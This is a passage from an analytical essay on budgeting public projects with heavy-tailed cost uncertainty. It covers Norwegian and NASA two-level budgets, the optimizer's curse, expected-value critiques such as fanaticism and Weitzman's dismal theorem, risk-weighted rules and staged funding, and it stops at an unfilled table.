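For an agency funding many small projects, the mean is the natural basis for the total budget. The total cost will be close to the sum of the means, and individual overruns matter little if the agency can move money between projects. A reserve can cover the remaining variation. The agency should calculate this reserve for the total instead of adding up reserves for each project, and then needs a rule for dividing it. GAO's *Allocating, Phasing, and Converting a Risk Adjusted Cost Estimate* describes one that gives more to items with larger standard deviations. That rule can't be used for costs with a tail index of 2 or less, because their standard deviations are infinite.

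If a single large project overruns, nothing offsets the extra cost. The mean should still be used to compare costs and benefits, provided it is finite and reflects what the authority would actually spend, but the newsvendor rule is a better guide for setting the budget. Decision-makers should see the CTE beside that budget so they know how much more money they may be asked for if it runs out.

Bitten and Hunt's simulations of NASA programmes support treating the cases differently, but not budgeting every large project at a high percentile. In their model, an overrun on one mission delays or reduces funding for others. Bitten and Hunt judged the 70th percentile best for a mix of missions costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion, and the 55th best for a portfolio of identical $700 million missions. For a single $4 billion mission, they suggest the 50th or lower. That mission cost an average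 of $4.65 billion when budgeted at the 50th percentile and $5.33 billion at the 80th, because a mission in the model spends at least what it receives. The simulations don't count the harm to the public from delaying a safety measure, which could justify a higher percentile.

Most agencies have both kinds of project, and one heavy-tailed measure can undo the benefit of pooling the rest. Suppose an agency adds the safety measure, with its narrower interval, to a hundred projects that cost $10 million each. Raising the measure's budget from the median to P80 takes another $2.25 billion, but cancelling all hundred small projects would free only $1 billion. The agency can safely budget the small projects to their means as a group, but the safety measure needs a separate reserve.

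## Two-level budgets in Norway and at NASA

Norway's government and NASA both set two budgets for a large project. The manager works to the lower one, usually the median cost estimate, while the owner holds a reserve that brings the total to a higher percentile. The split is meant to give the protection that is optimal under the newsvendor rule when shortfalls are costly, without tempting the manager to spend the reserve.

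Bitten and Hunt compare managers to drivers with antilock brakes, who drive faster and brake later because they feel safer. A manager with spare money tends to find a use for it, such as one more test. *Room to Manoeuvre*, a paper on project reserves, adds that people are tempted to spend a reserve too quickly while plenty seems to be left.

### The Norwegian rules

Norway's scheme followed a series of large overruns in the 1990s. Bakke, Knudssøn and Larsen (2014), journalists at the public broadcaster NRK, describe in *Kvalitetssikret etter alle statens regler* how the working group behind the scheme split in 1999. The Finance Ministry wanted managers to work to P50 and the ministries to hold a reserve up to P85. The other ministries in the group opposed the reserve because they feared that agencies would spend the money once parliament had granted it. Most of the bodies that the government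 consulted agreed with these ministries, but the government sided with the Finance Ministry and introduced the scheme in 2000.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025) sets out the rules in force since November 2025. They cover most state investment projects with a total budget above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects. Statnett, which runs the electricity grid, is outside the scheme and checks its own projects.

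Outside consultants review each project twice. The first review, QA1, comes before the cabinet chooses a concept and covers a cost-benefit analysis of at least two different solutions and of doing nothing. The second, QA2, comes before parliament votes on the money and covers the cost estimate and the plan for managing the work.

The project then gets two budgets. The agency should deliver the project within the target budget, normally P50. Parliament adopts the total budget as a ceiling, normally P85 minus the value of a reduction list, which is a ranked set of simplifications the project could make if money ran short. If P85 were 1.10 billion kroner and the list held 40 million kroner of possible cuts, the government would ask parliament for 1.06 billion.

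Much of the difference between the two budgets is permission to spend money that has not been set aside. Yearly funding plans follow the target budget, so when a road, railway or military project needs more, the extra must usually come from money already allocated, presumably at the expense of other projects. This works as long as the extra sums are small.

*In search of success* (Welde 2025) puts the average cost of a review at €270,000 for QA1 and €230,000 for QA2, and the total at less than 0.2 percent of project costs. Delay can cost much more. Bakke and colleagues followed the replacement of Norway's ageing rescue helicopters. Officials began studying the replacement in 1996 and were ready to buy in 2003, but the Finance Ministry then required a new study to meet the scheme's rules. By 2014 the yearly maintenance budget for the old fleet was 500 million kroner, about the price of one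 new helicopter.

### What the projects cost

In *State of Norwegian Projects*, Klakegg (2025) reports that 94 projects cost on average 4.4 percent more than their targets but 4.8 percent less than their total budgets. The middle column of the table below shows the proportion of projects that would have fallen into each of three groups if the budgets had been exact percentiles.

| Final cost | Expected share | Actual share |
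|---|---|---|
| Below the target (P50) | 50 percent | 41 percent |
| Between the target and the total budget | 35 percent | 33 percent |
| Above the total budget (about P85) | 15 percent | 26 percent |

The targets were close to true medians, since chance could turn 50 percent into 41 in a sample this small. Chance is a poor explanation for the last row, because if the total budgets were true P85s and the projects independent, this many overruns would occur less than once in a hundred such samples. Other studies of the scheme found similar shares. In *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022), about 25 percent of 96 projects overran. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) covers 111 projects, of which three in four finished under budget, with an average saving of 5 percent. They finished ten months late on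 average, and only about a third met both their cost and their time targets.

The reduction list may account for part of the excess, because it puts the total budget below P85. Klakegg's two averages imply that the budget was typically 1.044 / 0.952, or about 1.10, times the target. A lognormal curve fitted to the shares in the table would put the true P85 at about 1.14 times the target. Reduction lists worth 4 or 5 percent of the target would be enough to explain the difference. *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) found unbiased P50s and reasonably well-calibrated ranges in 69 of the projects, which is consistent with this explanation.

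Some of the improvement since the 1990s came from higher estimates. In a study of Norwegian roads, Odeck and Welde found that the reviews reduced overruns without making the authorities' estimates more accurate. The authorities had begun to overestimate systematically, and the outside consultants' estimates were closer to the final costs.

Most of these figures come from researchers in or close to the Concept programme, which the Finance Ministry funds at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Bakke and colleagues found that researchers there had written some of the reviews that the ministry later paid them to study. These ties are a reason for caution about the researchers' conclusions, but less so about the costs, because the project reports are generally public.

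A more serious gap is that results for finished projects exclude unfinished ones that are over budget. Welde lists four that were over budget in early 2025: the Rogfast undersea road tunnel by 19 percent, a road project in the north by 37 percent, the Viking Age Museum by 41 percent and the Life Science Building by 84 percent. Together they represent about €4 billion of investment.

### Growth before the budget is set

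The comparison with the target starts when parliament approves the money, and by then the estimate has usually risen. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold (2025), in *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, cite several studies that found increases of tens of percent during planning, even in projects that had passed QA1. If a project's estimate rises by 30 percent in that phase and its final cost then exceeds the target by 4.4 percent, the project costs 36 percent more than the cabinet expected when it chose the concept. The published record includes only the 4.4 percent.

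The later estimate is a fair baseline for a parliament that votes on it. But most of the projects that are stopped are stopped earlier. *The Norwegian state project model* (Hanssen 2025), a presentation by a Finance Ministry official, reports that 71 of 128 proposals were rejected or put on hold after QA1, compared with 29 of 237 after QA2. The decision that stops the most projects therefore relies on the estimate most likely to be too low.

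In 2017 the ministry responded by requiring a cost target for the planning phase and a log of every change. Welde and colleagues examined 20 projects under these rules and found that the estimate at the end of planning averaged only 3 percent above this early target. About three quarters of the logged changes raised costs, mostly because planners had worked out the project in more detail. Deliberate changes to scope and design brought costs back down.

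This is good evidence that the early target restrains costs once it is set. However, the agencies in the study set it some time after the cabinet's choice. For transport projects, they waited until the municipality had approved a plan, and for buildings, until a further clarification phase was over. The 3 percent therefore excludes cost growth between the cabinet's choice and the setting of the target, which Welde and colleagues recommend studying. They also had no data on benefits, so some projects may have stayed near their targets by delivering less.

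### A nearly fixed reserve

P85 may also fail to reflect how risky a project is. An appendix to the report by Bakke and colleagues lists the reviewers' P50 and P85 figures for projects from 2000 to 2008. One critic who worked from the journalists' data found that P85 was almost a fixed 1.1 times P50. Klakegg's averages give the same typical ratio. The 2021 study of 69 projects supports the claim that the ratio hardly varied with risk, since the width of a project's range did not help identify the more uncertain projects.

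A ratio of 1.1 implies a very narrow curve. P85 lies 1.036 standard deviations above the centre of a normal curve, so for a lognormal cost

σ = ln(1.1) / 1.036 ≈ 0.09

The 90 percent range then extends only about 16 percent either way. GAO's rule of thumb for where the mean falls implied a σ of at least 0.25 for ordinary projects. With the narrower spread, an overrun of 84 percent, like that of the Life Science Building, would be more than six standard deviations above the median. Its probability would be below one in a billion, so if a project overran that much without a large change in scope, its curve was wrong.

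Similar reserves can be reasonable. After years of planning, one road may be about as predictable as another, and the ranges were roughly right on average. The problem is that unusual projects get about the same reserve as the rest. Outside reviewers probably help a little. *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), found that reviewers consistently rated uncertainty higher than the project teams did.

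### Whether managers spend the reserve

If managers treated the reserve as theirs to spend, costs would rise towards the total budget, and unusually many projects would finish between the target and that limit. In fact 33 percent did, slightly below the 35 percent expected. An earlier study, *Updates on Project Governance in Norway* (Berg, 2014), reviewed 52 completed projects, of which 14 had exceeded their budgets. Few had both made many changes and spent their contingency, which Berg took as evidence that the risk analyses were not driving up costs. Berg led the 1999 working group and had a stake in the answer, but Klakegg's larger sample gives no reason to doubt that conclusion.

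So the fear that the other ministries expressed in 1999 has not come true in any obvious way, but that doesn't prove that splitting the budget was the reason. A proper test would compare these projects with similar ones whose managers controlled the full P85 from the start, and none of the Norwegian studies does this. Managers may also have spent up to the target on unnecessary work, although 41 percent finished below it.

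### NASA's 70 percent rule

NASA introduced probabilistic budgets in 2006. It first relied on the portfolio effect but later changed the policy to account for managers who don't return unspent money. In the version Bitten and Hunt describe, NASA budgets a project at the 70 percent joint confidence level, which means a 70 percent chance of meeting both its cost and its schedule. The manager receives enough for 50 percent confidence. Headquarters holds the difference and can use it for any project that exceeds its funding.

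NASA's rule is stricter than a P70 cost budget because the 70 percent confidence is for meeting both cost and schedule. If the two were independent, each would need a confidence of about 84 percent, close to Norway's P85, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70. In practice, late projects also tend to be expensive, so the equivalent cost percentile lies between 70 and 84.

Bitten and Hunt tested different levels on a simulated portfolio of 25 missions: eleven at $200 million, nine at $700 million and five at $1.5 billion. They based the spread of each cost curve on past missions. They counted a breach when a mission exceeded its baseline by more than 15 percent of development cost, a threshold modelled on the one at which NASA must notify Congress.

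| Budget confidence | Cost growth over baseline | Missions in breach | Years to launch 20 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 47 percent | 76 percent | 25.8 |
| 50 percent | 22 percent | 47 percent | 22.7 |
| 70 percent | 11 percent | 23 percent | 23.1 |
| 80 percent | 4 percent | 13 percent | 22.7 |

At least part of the apparent gain from raising NASA's budgets from the 20th percentile, where they had historically been, to the 70th comes from measuring cost growth against a higher baseline. If the new baseline were a third higher than the old one, growth would fall from 47 to about 11 percent even if every mission cost the same as before. Launch times don't have this problem, and they stop improving at around the 50th percentile. Beyond that point, the main gain is in keeping promises to Congress, which has value but doesn't launch more spacecraft. Budgets from the 55th to the 70th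 percentile all led to about the same number of launches, and Bitten and Hunt preferred the 70th because it kept closest to plan.

The runs in the table don't test splitting the budget either, because managers in them received the whole sum. In separate runs, Bitten and Hunt kept the budget at 70 percent confidence and varied the manager's share. Most measures were best when the manager's share was set at 40 to 50 percent confidence, though breaches kept rising as the share fell. These runs are the most direct support for NASA's two levels, but the model assumes that missions never spend less than they receive, which is the behaviour the split is supposed to correct.

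The best levels also depended on the portfolio. For the identical missions, the best budget level was 55 percent and the best funding level was 40 percent. Bitten and Hunt recommend a separate analysis for each portfolio, which is hard to reconcile with a single agency-wide rule.

### NASA's record

GAO's *NASA* (2026), the latest yearly audit of the agency's major projects, covers 18 projects in development. In the past year, three reported overruns totalling $501.4 million and two reported delays totalling two months. The portfolio's cumulative overruns rose from $4.4 billion to nearly $4.7 billion. An early audit, summarised in the National Space Society's *GAO – NASA Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects*, found that 10 of 13 projects had significant cost or schedule growth within two or three years of their baselines. NASA seems to keep to its baselines better now, though the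 two counts cover different periods and can't be compared directly.

The remaining overruns are concentrated in very few projects. According to GAO's summary, reprinted by NASA Watch (2026), the Orion crew capsule accounts for almost 75 percent of the cumulative total, or roughly $3.5 billion. The previous audit, GAO's *NASA* (2025), found that most projects that had finished development since 2009 avoided significant overruns, while three of 53 accounted for almost half of the total. NASA could follow a 70 percent rule perfectly and still have a record like this one, because such a rule allows three projects in ten to miss their cost or schedule and sets no limit on how far they miss.

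Some of the largest costs also have no baseline against which to measure an overrun. In a letter to NASA, GAO noted that the agency had taken no steps to create a life-cycle cost estimate for Artemis III, a mission in its programme to return astronauts to the moon.

### Costs that span orders of magnitude

Neither scheme has been tested on a project whose cost might be $100 million or $10 billion. The Norwegian projects had been through years of planning before parliament set their budgets, and their reserves were about a tenth of the target. NASA's simulations covered missions of different sizes, from $200 million to $4 billion, but the uncertainty about each mission's cost came from the record of earlier spacecraft, a record with fairly thin tails.

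Applying the Norwegian percentiles to the hypothetical safety measure shows how different the task would be. The last row gives the median final cost of projects that exceed their target, which is the 75th percentile of the whole curve.

| | Norwegian project with a $1 billion target | Safety measure, factor of 10 each way | Safety measure, factor of 100 each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's target (P50) | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
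| Owner's limit (P85) | $1.1 billion | $4.3 billion | $18 billion |
| Median final cost if the target is exceeded | $1.06 billion | $2.6 billion | $6.6 billion |

A Norwegian agency can often find another 6 percent by postponing other work. It could not find several times the original budget that way, so the owner of the safety measure would need to have the money already or a firm promise of it. The limit would also be harder to defend, because with the wider interval, $18 billion is barely a third of the mean cost but close to the measure's $20 billion in benefits.

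The manager's target would also be much less useful. Missing a target by 6 percent may reflect how well the manager ran the project, but missing it by 160 or 560 percent mostly means that the work was much harder than the estimators thought. Half of all such measures would miss the target even with perfect management. An owner who receives a request for that much more money must reconsider whether the measure is worth its cost.

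## Expected value and its critics

The standard rule for deciding whether a measure is worth its cost is to fund it if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. The argument for this rule has three premises:

1. A planner can assign a probability and a value to every possible outcome of funding the measure and of not funding it.
2. Only the sum of those values, each multiplied by its probability, matters in comparing the two options.
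3. The authority should choose the option with the larger sum.

Suppose the hypothetical safety measure has a 1 percent chance of preventing a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. Its expected benefit is then $20 billion, so the rule favours funding it if we use the narrower cost interval, which has a mean of $2.7 billion, but not if we use the wider one, which has a mean of $50 billion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the general form of this rule, expected utility theory, as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. Utility measures how much an outcome matters, so losing a dollar can matter more to a poor person. The entry lists four challenges to it: unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

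The usual defence of the second premise is that gains and losses average out over many decisions, as in Garcia and Wallace's coin toss. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao extends this to single choices. Zhao argues that almost everyone would prefer a long series of decisions that all maximise expected value to a series that doesn't, and that each choice should follow the policy that is best for the series. Both arguments are less persuasive when one decision is large enough to outweigh all the others.

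### Noisy estimates

Planners can only estimate expected costs and benefits, and their estimates contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that planners who choose the option that looks best on such estimates will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to look best when the error favours it.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, as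 they acknowledged in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the published 0.22, although the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

The effect on costs can be much larger. Suppose ten safety measures would each cost $100 million, and the estimates have lognormal errors with a σ of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The lowest of ten draws from a standard normal curve averages −1.54, so the cheapest-looking measure typically has an estimate of

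100 × e^(−1.54) ≈ $21 million

An authority that funds this measure will typically pay nearly five times the estimate, even though no estimator was optimistic or dishonest. The measure can cost less than its estimate only if all ten estimates were too high, a one-in-1,024 chance. Strong selection could therefore produce a record like that of the nuclear projects, 96 percent of which overran. But a government choosing a reactor probably doesn't have ten interchangeable candidates.

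Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, use the same reasoning against Flyvbjerg's claim that honest errors would scatter around zero. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. The selected projects overran by about 15 percent on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and by about 30 percent when it was 50 percent. In a pool ten times as large, with errors of 40 percent and one project in ten selected, the average overrun was almost 40 percent. Actual average overruns in 21 studies ranged from zero to 50 percent.

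The simulation may understate the effect, because errors already in the listed figures probably made the projects look more different from one another than they were, and selection causes larger overruns when projects are similar. But the simulated officials choose by the benefit-cost ratio alone, while some studies that Eliasson and Fosgerau cite found that real officials give it little or no weight. Eliasson and Fosgerau conclude only that overruns don't prove deception, and they accept that other sources provide substantial evidence of it.

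Their results also show the limits of two common remedies. Adding the same uplift to every project makes the total budget more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. Requiring a higher benefit-cost ratio widens the average gap between forecast and outcome, because a project then needs a larger favourable error to pass. The wider gap is no reason to abandon the stricter test, which still selects better projects on average.

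### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the planner would have expected before seeing the estimate. A reference class of past projects can supply the prior. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. If costs are lognormal, the planner does the same calculation with their logarithms.

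Suppose that the true costs of safety measures have a median of $100 million and a σ of 1, and that the errors also have a σ of 1. The prior and the estimate then have equal weight, so an estimate of $21 million becomes a median of

√(21 × 100) ≈ $46 million

and a mean of about $59 million. With ten such measures to choose from, the lowest estimate would typically be about $11 million and the true cost of that measure about $34 million. It would overrun threefold and still cost only a third as much as the median measure. In the earlier example, where all ten measures cost the same, the right adjustment is to ignore the estimates completely.

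A prior can also reduce the spread. If the wider interval describes only the error in that safety measure's estimate, and past measures of the same kind had a median of $1 billion and the narrower spread, combining the estimate with this prior would cut the mean from $50 billion to about $2.2 billion. But if the estimators had already used those past measures to set the interval, the adjustment would count the same evidence twice.

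Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell makes a broader argument in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, but ranking them by raw averages puts the second first. Karnofsky thinks donors make the same mistake when they multiply several guesses together and act on the product.

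In Karnofsky's formal example, the prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is

X / (X² + 1)

This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Once X is above 1, a bigger claim with proportionally bigger error is worth less. Donors often try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99 percent chance that the estimate is worthless, but their result still grows with X.

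The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that Karnofsky's objection applies to careless calculation and leaves the expected-value rule intact. Ord is right, and Karnofsky's formula is itself an expected value. Ord also objected that a normal prior is wrong for extreme cases, and the formula does depend heavily on the choice of prior. If the prior is symmetric with power-law tails and a tail index a below 2, the adjusted value of a very large claim X changes roughly as X^(1 − a). When a is above 1, the adjusted value still falls as X grows, but more slowly than under a normal prior. When a is below 1, it grows without limit. Shrinking an estimate therefore protects against extravagant claims only if the planner already believes that extreme values are rare enough.

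Priors are also hard to agree on. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the best 5 percent of charities. If the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the figure is about $4,500. Karnofsky concludes that intuition often does better than an explicit formula but admits that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. A public authority has more reason to write down its prior, so that auditors and rival sponsors can challenge it.

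### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Under the expected-value rule, a large enough outcome can determine the choice however improbable it is. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives the example of a donor with $2,000. Giving it to one charity will certainly prevent a death from malaria. Another charity does speculative physics research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. The rule favours donating to the physics research even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

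Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one. For any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is some larger value V such that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that the long-run defence of expected value fails in such cases because people live only once, and too briefly for outcomes to average out.

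Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so long shots can succeed for the world as a whole even if they rarely succeed for any one person. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a one-in-a-million chance needs about 700,000 independent attempts before success is more likely than not, and measures against the same disaster are not independent.

Ignoring small probabilities has problems of its own. Barrington (2022) points out that the result depends on how one describes the world. A disaster with a 1 percent chance this century has a chance of about one in 3.7 million on any given day. An authority that ignores risks below one in a million would act on this risk if it considered the whole century but ignore it if it considered one day at a time. It would also see no benefit in making an ignored risk a hundred times smaller.

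*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of avoiding the problem has a drawback. In the paper's example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years, then for one worth 100 years at 99.9 percent of that probability, and so on. Each trade seems clearly good. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

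Anyone who considers the final ticket worse than the first has to reject one of the trades or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it rejects such a trade however large the gain, and reckless if it accepts the whole series. They find both kinds of theory implausible and don't choose between them.

Timid theories usually put an upper limit on value. The value of another good outcome then depends on how close the world already is to the limit, so whether to take a gamble today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. Wilkinson considers this harder to accept than fanaticism, and in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument against objections from the philosophers Russell and Goodsell. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a compromise by Christian Tarsney, under which reason requires neither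 accepting nor refusing such gambles.

This dispute matters little for the cost of the safety measure, even with the wider interval. Costs with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded contribute only 2.5 percent of the $50 billion mean. Ignoring everything beyond the one-in-a-thousand level would still leave about $31 billion, more than the measure's benefits. The cases that account for most of the mean have a 5 percent chance of occurring, which is far too large to dismiss. The dispute matters more for the benefits, where a planner may be multiplying a guessed probability of one in a billion by the value of everything a disaster could destroy.

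### When the expectation is infinite

The expected-value rule also needs the sum to be finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argues that for some disasters it may not be, a result he calls the dismal theorem.

Weitzman assumes that people don't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread and have to infer it from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty turns a normal distribution into one with power-law tails. In the model, this distribution describes the logarithm of future consumption, and each lost dollar does more harm as people get poorer. Further down the logarithmic scale, the harm grows exponentially while the probability falls only as a power, so the expected loss is infinite.

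Expected suffering can be infinite even when the expected cost in dollars is finite. Suppose that damage ten times as large is 30 times less likely. Each tenfold range of damage then adds only a third as much to the expected cost as the range below it, so the total is finite. But if damage ten times as large causes 50 times as much suffering, each range adds more expected suffering than the one below it, and the total grows without limit.

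Nordhaus (2010) replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on how strongly people dislike risk. The condition on risk is especially demanding because the harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with these preferences would give up almost everything it had to remove even a remote chance of destitution. If the harm from destitution or extinction is finite, however large, the expected loss is also finite.

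Weitzman accepts that limiting the harm would make the sum finite, but doubts that anyone knows enough to set the limit with confidence. The answer would depend on the limit chosen, as the mean of the Pareto version of the safety measure depended on its ceiling. In a later reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) is more committed to the basic ideas about extreme uncertainty than to the particular mathematics. Corey Dethier suggests that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a political decision.

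Nordhaus has the stronger argument about the infinity itself, but Weitzman is more convincing that a finite estimate deserves little trust when it depends on a guessed limit. In either case, the theorem is a poor guide to spending. If the expected harm is infinite, every measure that makes the disaster even slightly less likely has an infinite expected benefit, so expected value can't rank them. If the cost of a measure might also be ruinous, the planner has to subtract one infinity from another, and the result is undefined.

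### Quantiles and risk weights

Some theorists replace the expected value with a different summary of the possible outcomes. *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) studies people who choose the option with the best median outcome, or the best outcome at some other quantile (a percentile expressed as a fraction). This rule needs only a ranking of the outcomes, and it gives an answer even when the mean is infinite. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) derives the rule from axioms about preferences. At the rule's extremes, people judge every option by its worst outcome or every option by its best.

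The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps the whole range of outcomes but gives bad ones extra weight. With two possible outcomes, where the better one has probability p, the value of an option is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function r represents the decision-maker's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives a 99 percent chance of the better outcome a weight of about 98 percent and roughly doubles the weight of the worse outcome, from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

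To compare the rules, suppose a measure has a 99 percent chance of costing $100 million and a 1 percent chance of costing $100 billion. The table shows the smallest certain benefit that would justify funding it under each rule, if the authority has to pay in full. In the last column, the higher cost is $1 trillion instead of $100 billion.

| Rule | Expensive case: $100 billion | Expensive case: $1 trillion |
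|---|---|---|
| Median, P80 or P95 cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected value | $1.1 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | $2.1 billion | $20 billion |
| P99.5 cost | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

The quantile rules either ignore the expensive case or treat it as certain. The median rule is also inconsistent between single measures and packages. If each of a hundred measures brings $500 million of benefits, the rule approves every one when they are assessed separately. But there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them costs $100 billion, twice their combined benefits, so the rule rejects them as a package.

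The median rule fails more seriously on the benefit side. A disaster with a 1 percent chance will most likely not happen, so the median benefit of preventing it is zero. An authority that followed the rule would never pay for protection against a disaster with less than an even chance. If it judged by the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes instead, it would treat the disaster with a 1 percent chance as certain and pay up to $2 trillion to prevent it.

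The risk-weighted rule avoids these jumps. Under it, removing a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion disaster is worth about $40 billion, compared with $20 billion under expected value. The rule roughly doubles the weight of both rare disasters and rare cost explosions, so it may not change the decision much when a measure involves both. It also doesn't solve the problems with extreme tails. An infinite sum is still infinite when its weights are doubled, and because p² is positive whenever p is, a large enough prize can still outweigh a sure good.

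The case for risk weights is still stronger than for quantiles, but an authority would have to defend its choice of r, and the theory doesn't determine how cautious a government should be.

### Costs can stop, but harms may not

A sponsor has more control over costs than over benefits, though most of these arguments treat the two alike. An authority can stop paying when a project becomes too expensive, but it can't limit the damage from a solar storm or an epidemic by refusing to spend more. A heavy tail in costs therefore matters less than the mean implies, while a heavy tail in harms can still count in full.

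Suppose the authority will spend at most $20 billion on the safety measure with the wider interval, and gets nothing if the work is unfinished at that point. It has an 86 percent chance of finishing. The spending limit reduces the expected benefit from $20 billion to about $17 billion and the expected cost from $50 billion to about $5 billion, so the measure gains about $12 billion on average instead of losing $30 billion. The cost estimate and the authority's attitude to risk stay the same.

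Some spending can't be stopped. Switzerland will have to store its nuclear waste whatever the repositories cost, and a telephone company that has torn out half its old equipment can't leave the network as it is. A measure may also cause harm that a spending limit doesn't contain. The calculation for the safety measure works only if the authority can stop spending at $20 billion and has the political will to do so.

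The same asymmetry makes inflated benefits more dangerous than underestimated costs. If spending is capped, underestimating a cost can lose at most the capped amount, but an exaggerated benefit has no natural ceiling and can justify almost any measure. Errors in benefits are also harder to discover, because an overrun appears in the accounts but nobody observes the disaster that a measure prevented. An authority choosing among several measures against rare disasters may well pick the one whose sponsors overestimated its benefits most. It should therefore reduce the claimed benefits at least as firmly as it raises the estimated costs.

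## Staged funding and the option to stop

An authority can often do better by releasing money for a measure in stages than by setting one budget at the start. It learns from each stage how hard the work is, and can stop if the rest would cost too much. Some measures are then worth starting even though their expected cost exceeds their benefits, while others are better delayed.

### Two kinds of cost uncertainty

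*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) separates two kinds of cost uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will take, and only doing the project resolves it. Input cost uncertainty is about prices and regulations, which change whether or not anyone is working on the project.

Technical uncertainty is a reason to start. In Pindyck's example, a project pays $2.80 on completion and its first phase costs $1. There is an even chance that the first phase finishes the job and an even chance that the job needs a second phase costing $4. The expected cost is $3, so a funder who commits to the whole project loses 20 cents on average. A funder who will walk away from the second phase instead gains

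−1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40

Early spending on a project advances the work and reduces uncertainty about the remaining cost. Waiting would not reduce that uncertainty, because the information comes only from doing the work. Pindyck expects this kind of uncertainty to dominate in research.

Uncertainty about input costs is a reason to wait. Suppose a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but the cost will soon fall to $2 or rise to $4 with equal probability. Starting now gains 20 cents. Waiting and building only if the cost falls gains 0.5 × ($3.20 − $2), or 60 cents, on average. This assumes that delay does no harm, which is rarely true of a safety measure. If the hazard would do more than 40 cents of damage in the meantime, the authority should start now.

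Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, and utilities expected to pay $1,435 for it on average. In the model, a utility should keep building as long as the expected cost of finishing stays below a critical figure. Without uncertainty, that figure was $1,550, which is less than $2,000 because the plant would take years to pay off. Technical uncertainty alone raised it to between $1,609 and $1,881, so the average plant was worth building. Adding the lower of Pindyck's two estimates of input cost uncertainty cut it to less than $1,300, so the average plant was no longer worth building. Most of the input cost uncertainty came from changing regulations.

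Under the higher estimate, utilities would have been right to stop work on plants that were 40 percent complete if stopping cost nothing and they could resume later. One utility cancelled a plant that was more than 90 percent complete. At the average expected cost, the last tenth of a plant would have cost about $144 a kilowatt, so under the model, cancelling was right only if finishing had become far more expensive.

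### How much more an unfinished project will cost

An authority deciding whether to continue needs to know the expected remaining cost. Suppose it knows only that the project has already cost x and isn't finished. If the total cost X follows a Pareto distribution with tail index a, the chance that it exceeds some larger sum y is

P(X > y | X > x) = (x / y)^a

The average total cost of such projects is the conditional tail expectation, ax / (a − 1). Subtracting the x already spent leaves

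E[X − x | X > x] = x / (a − 1)

The expected remaining cost therefore grows in proportion to the money already spent. The table compares the tail indices fitted to IT projects and NASA missions with a normal curve whose standard deviation is 30 percent of the estimate. All figures are multiples of the original estimate.

| Spent so far | Still to spend, normal | Still to spend, index 3.1 (NASA) | Still to spend, index 1.3 (IT) |
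|---|---|---|---|
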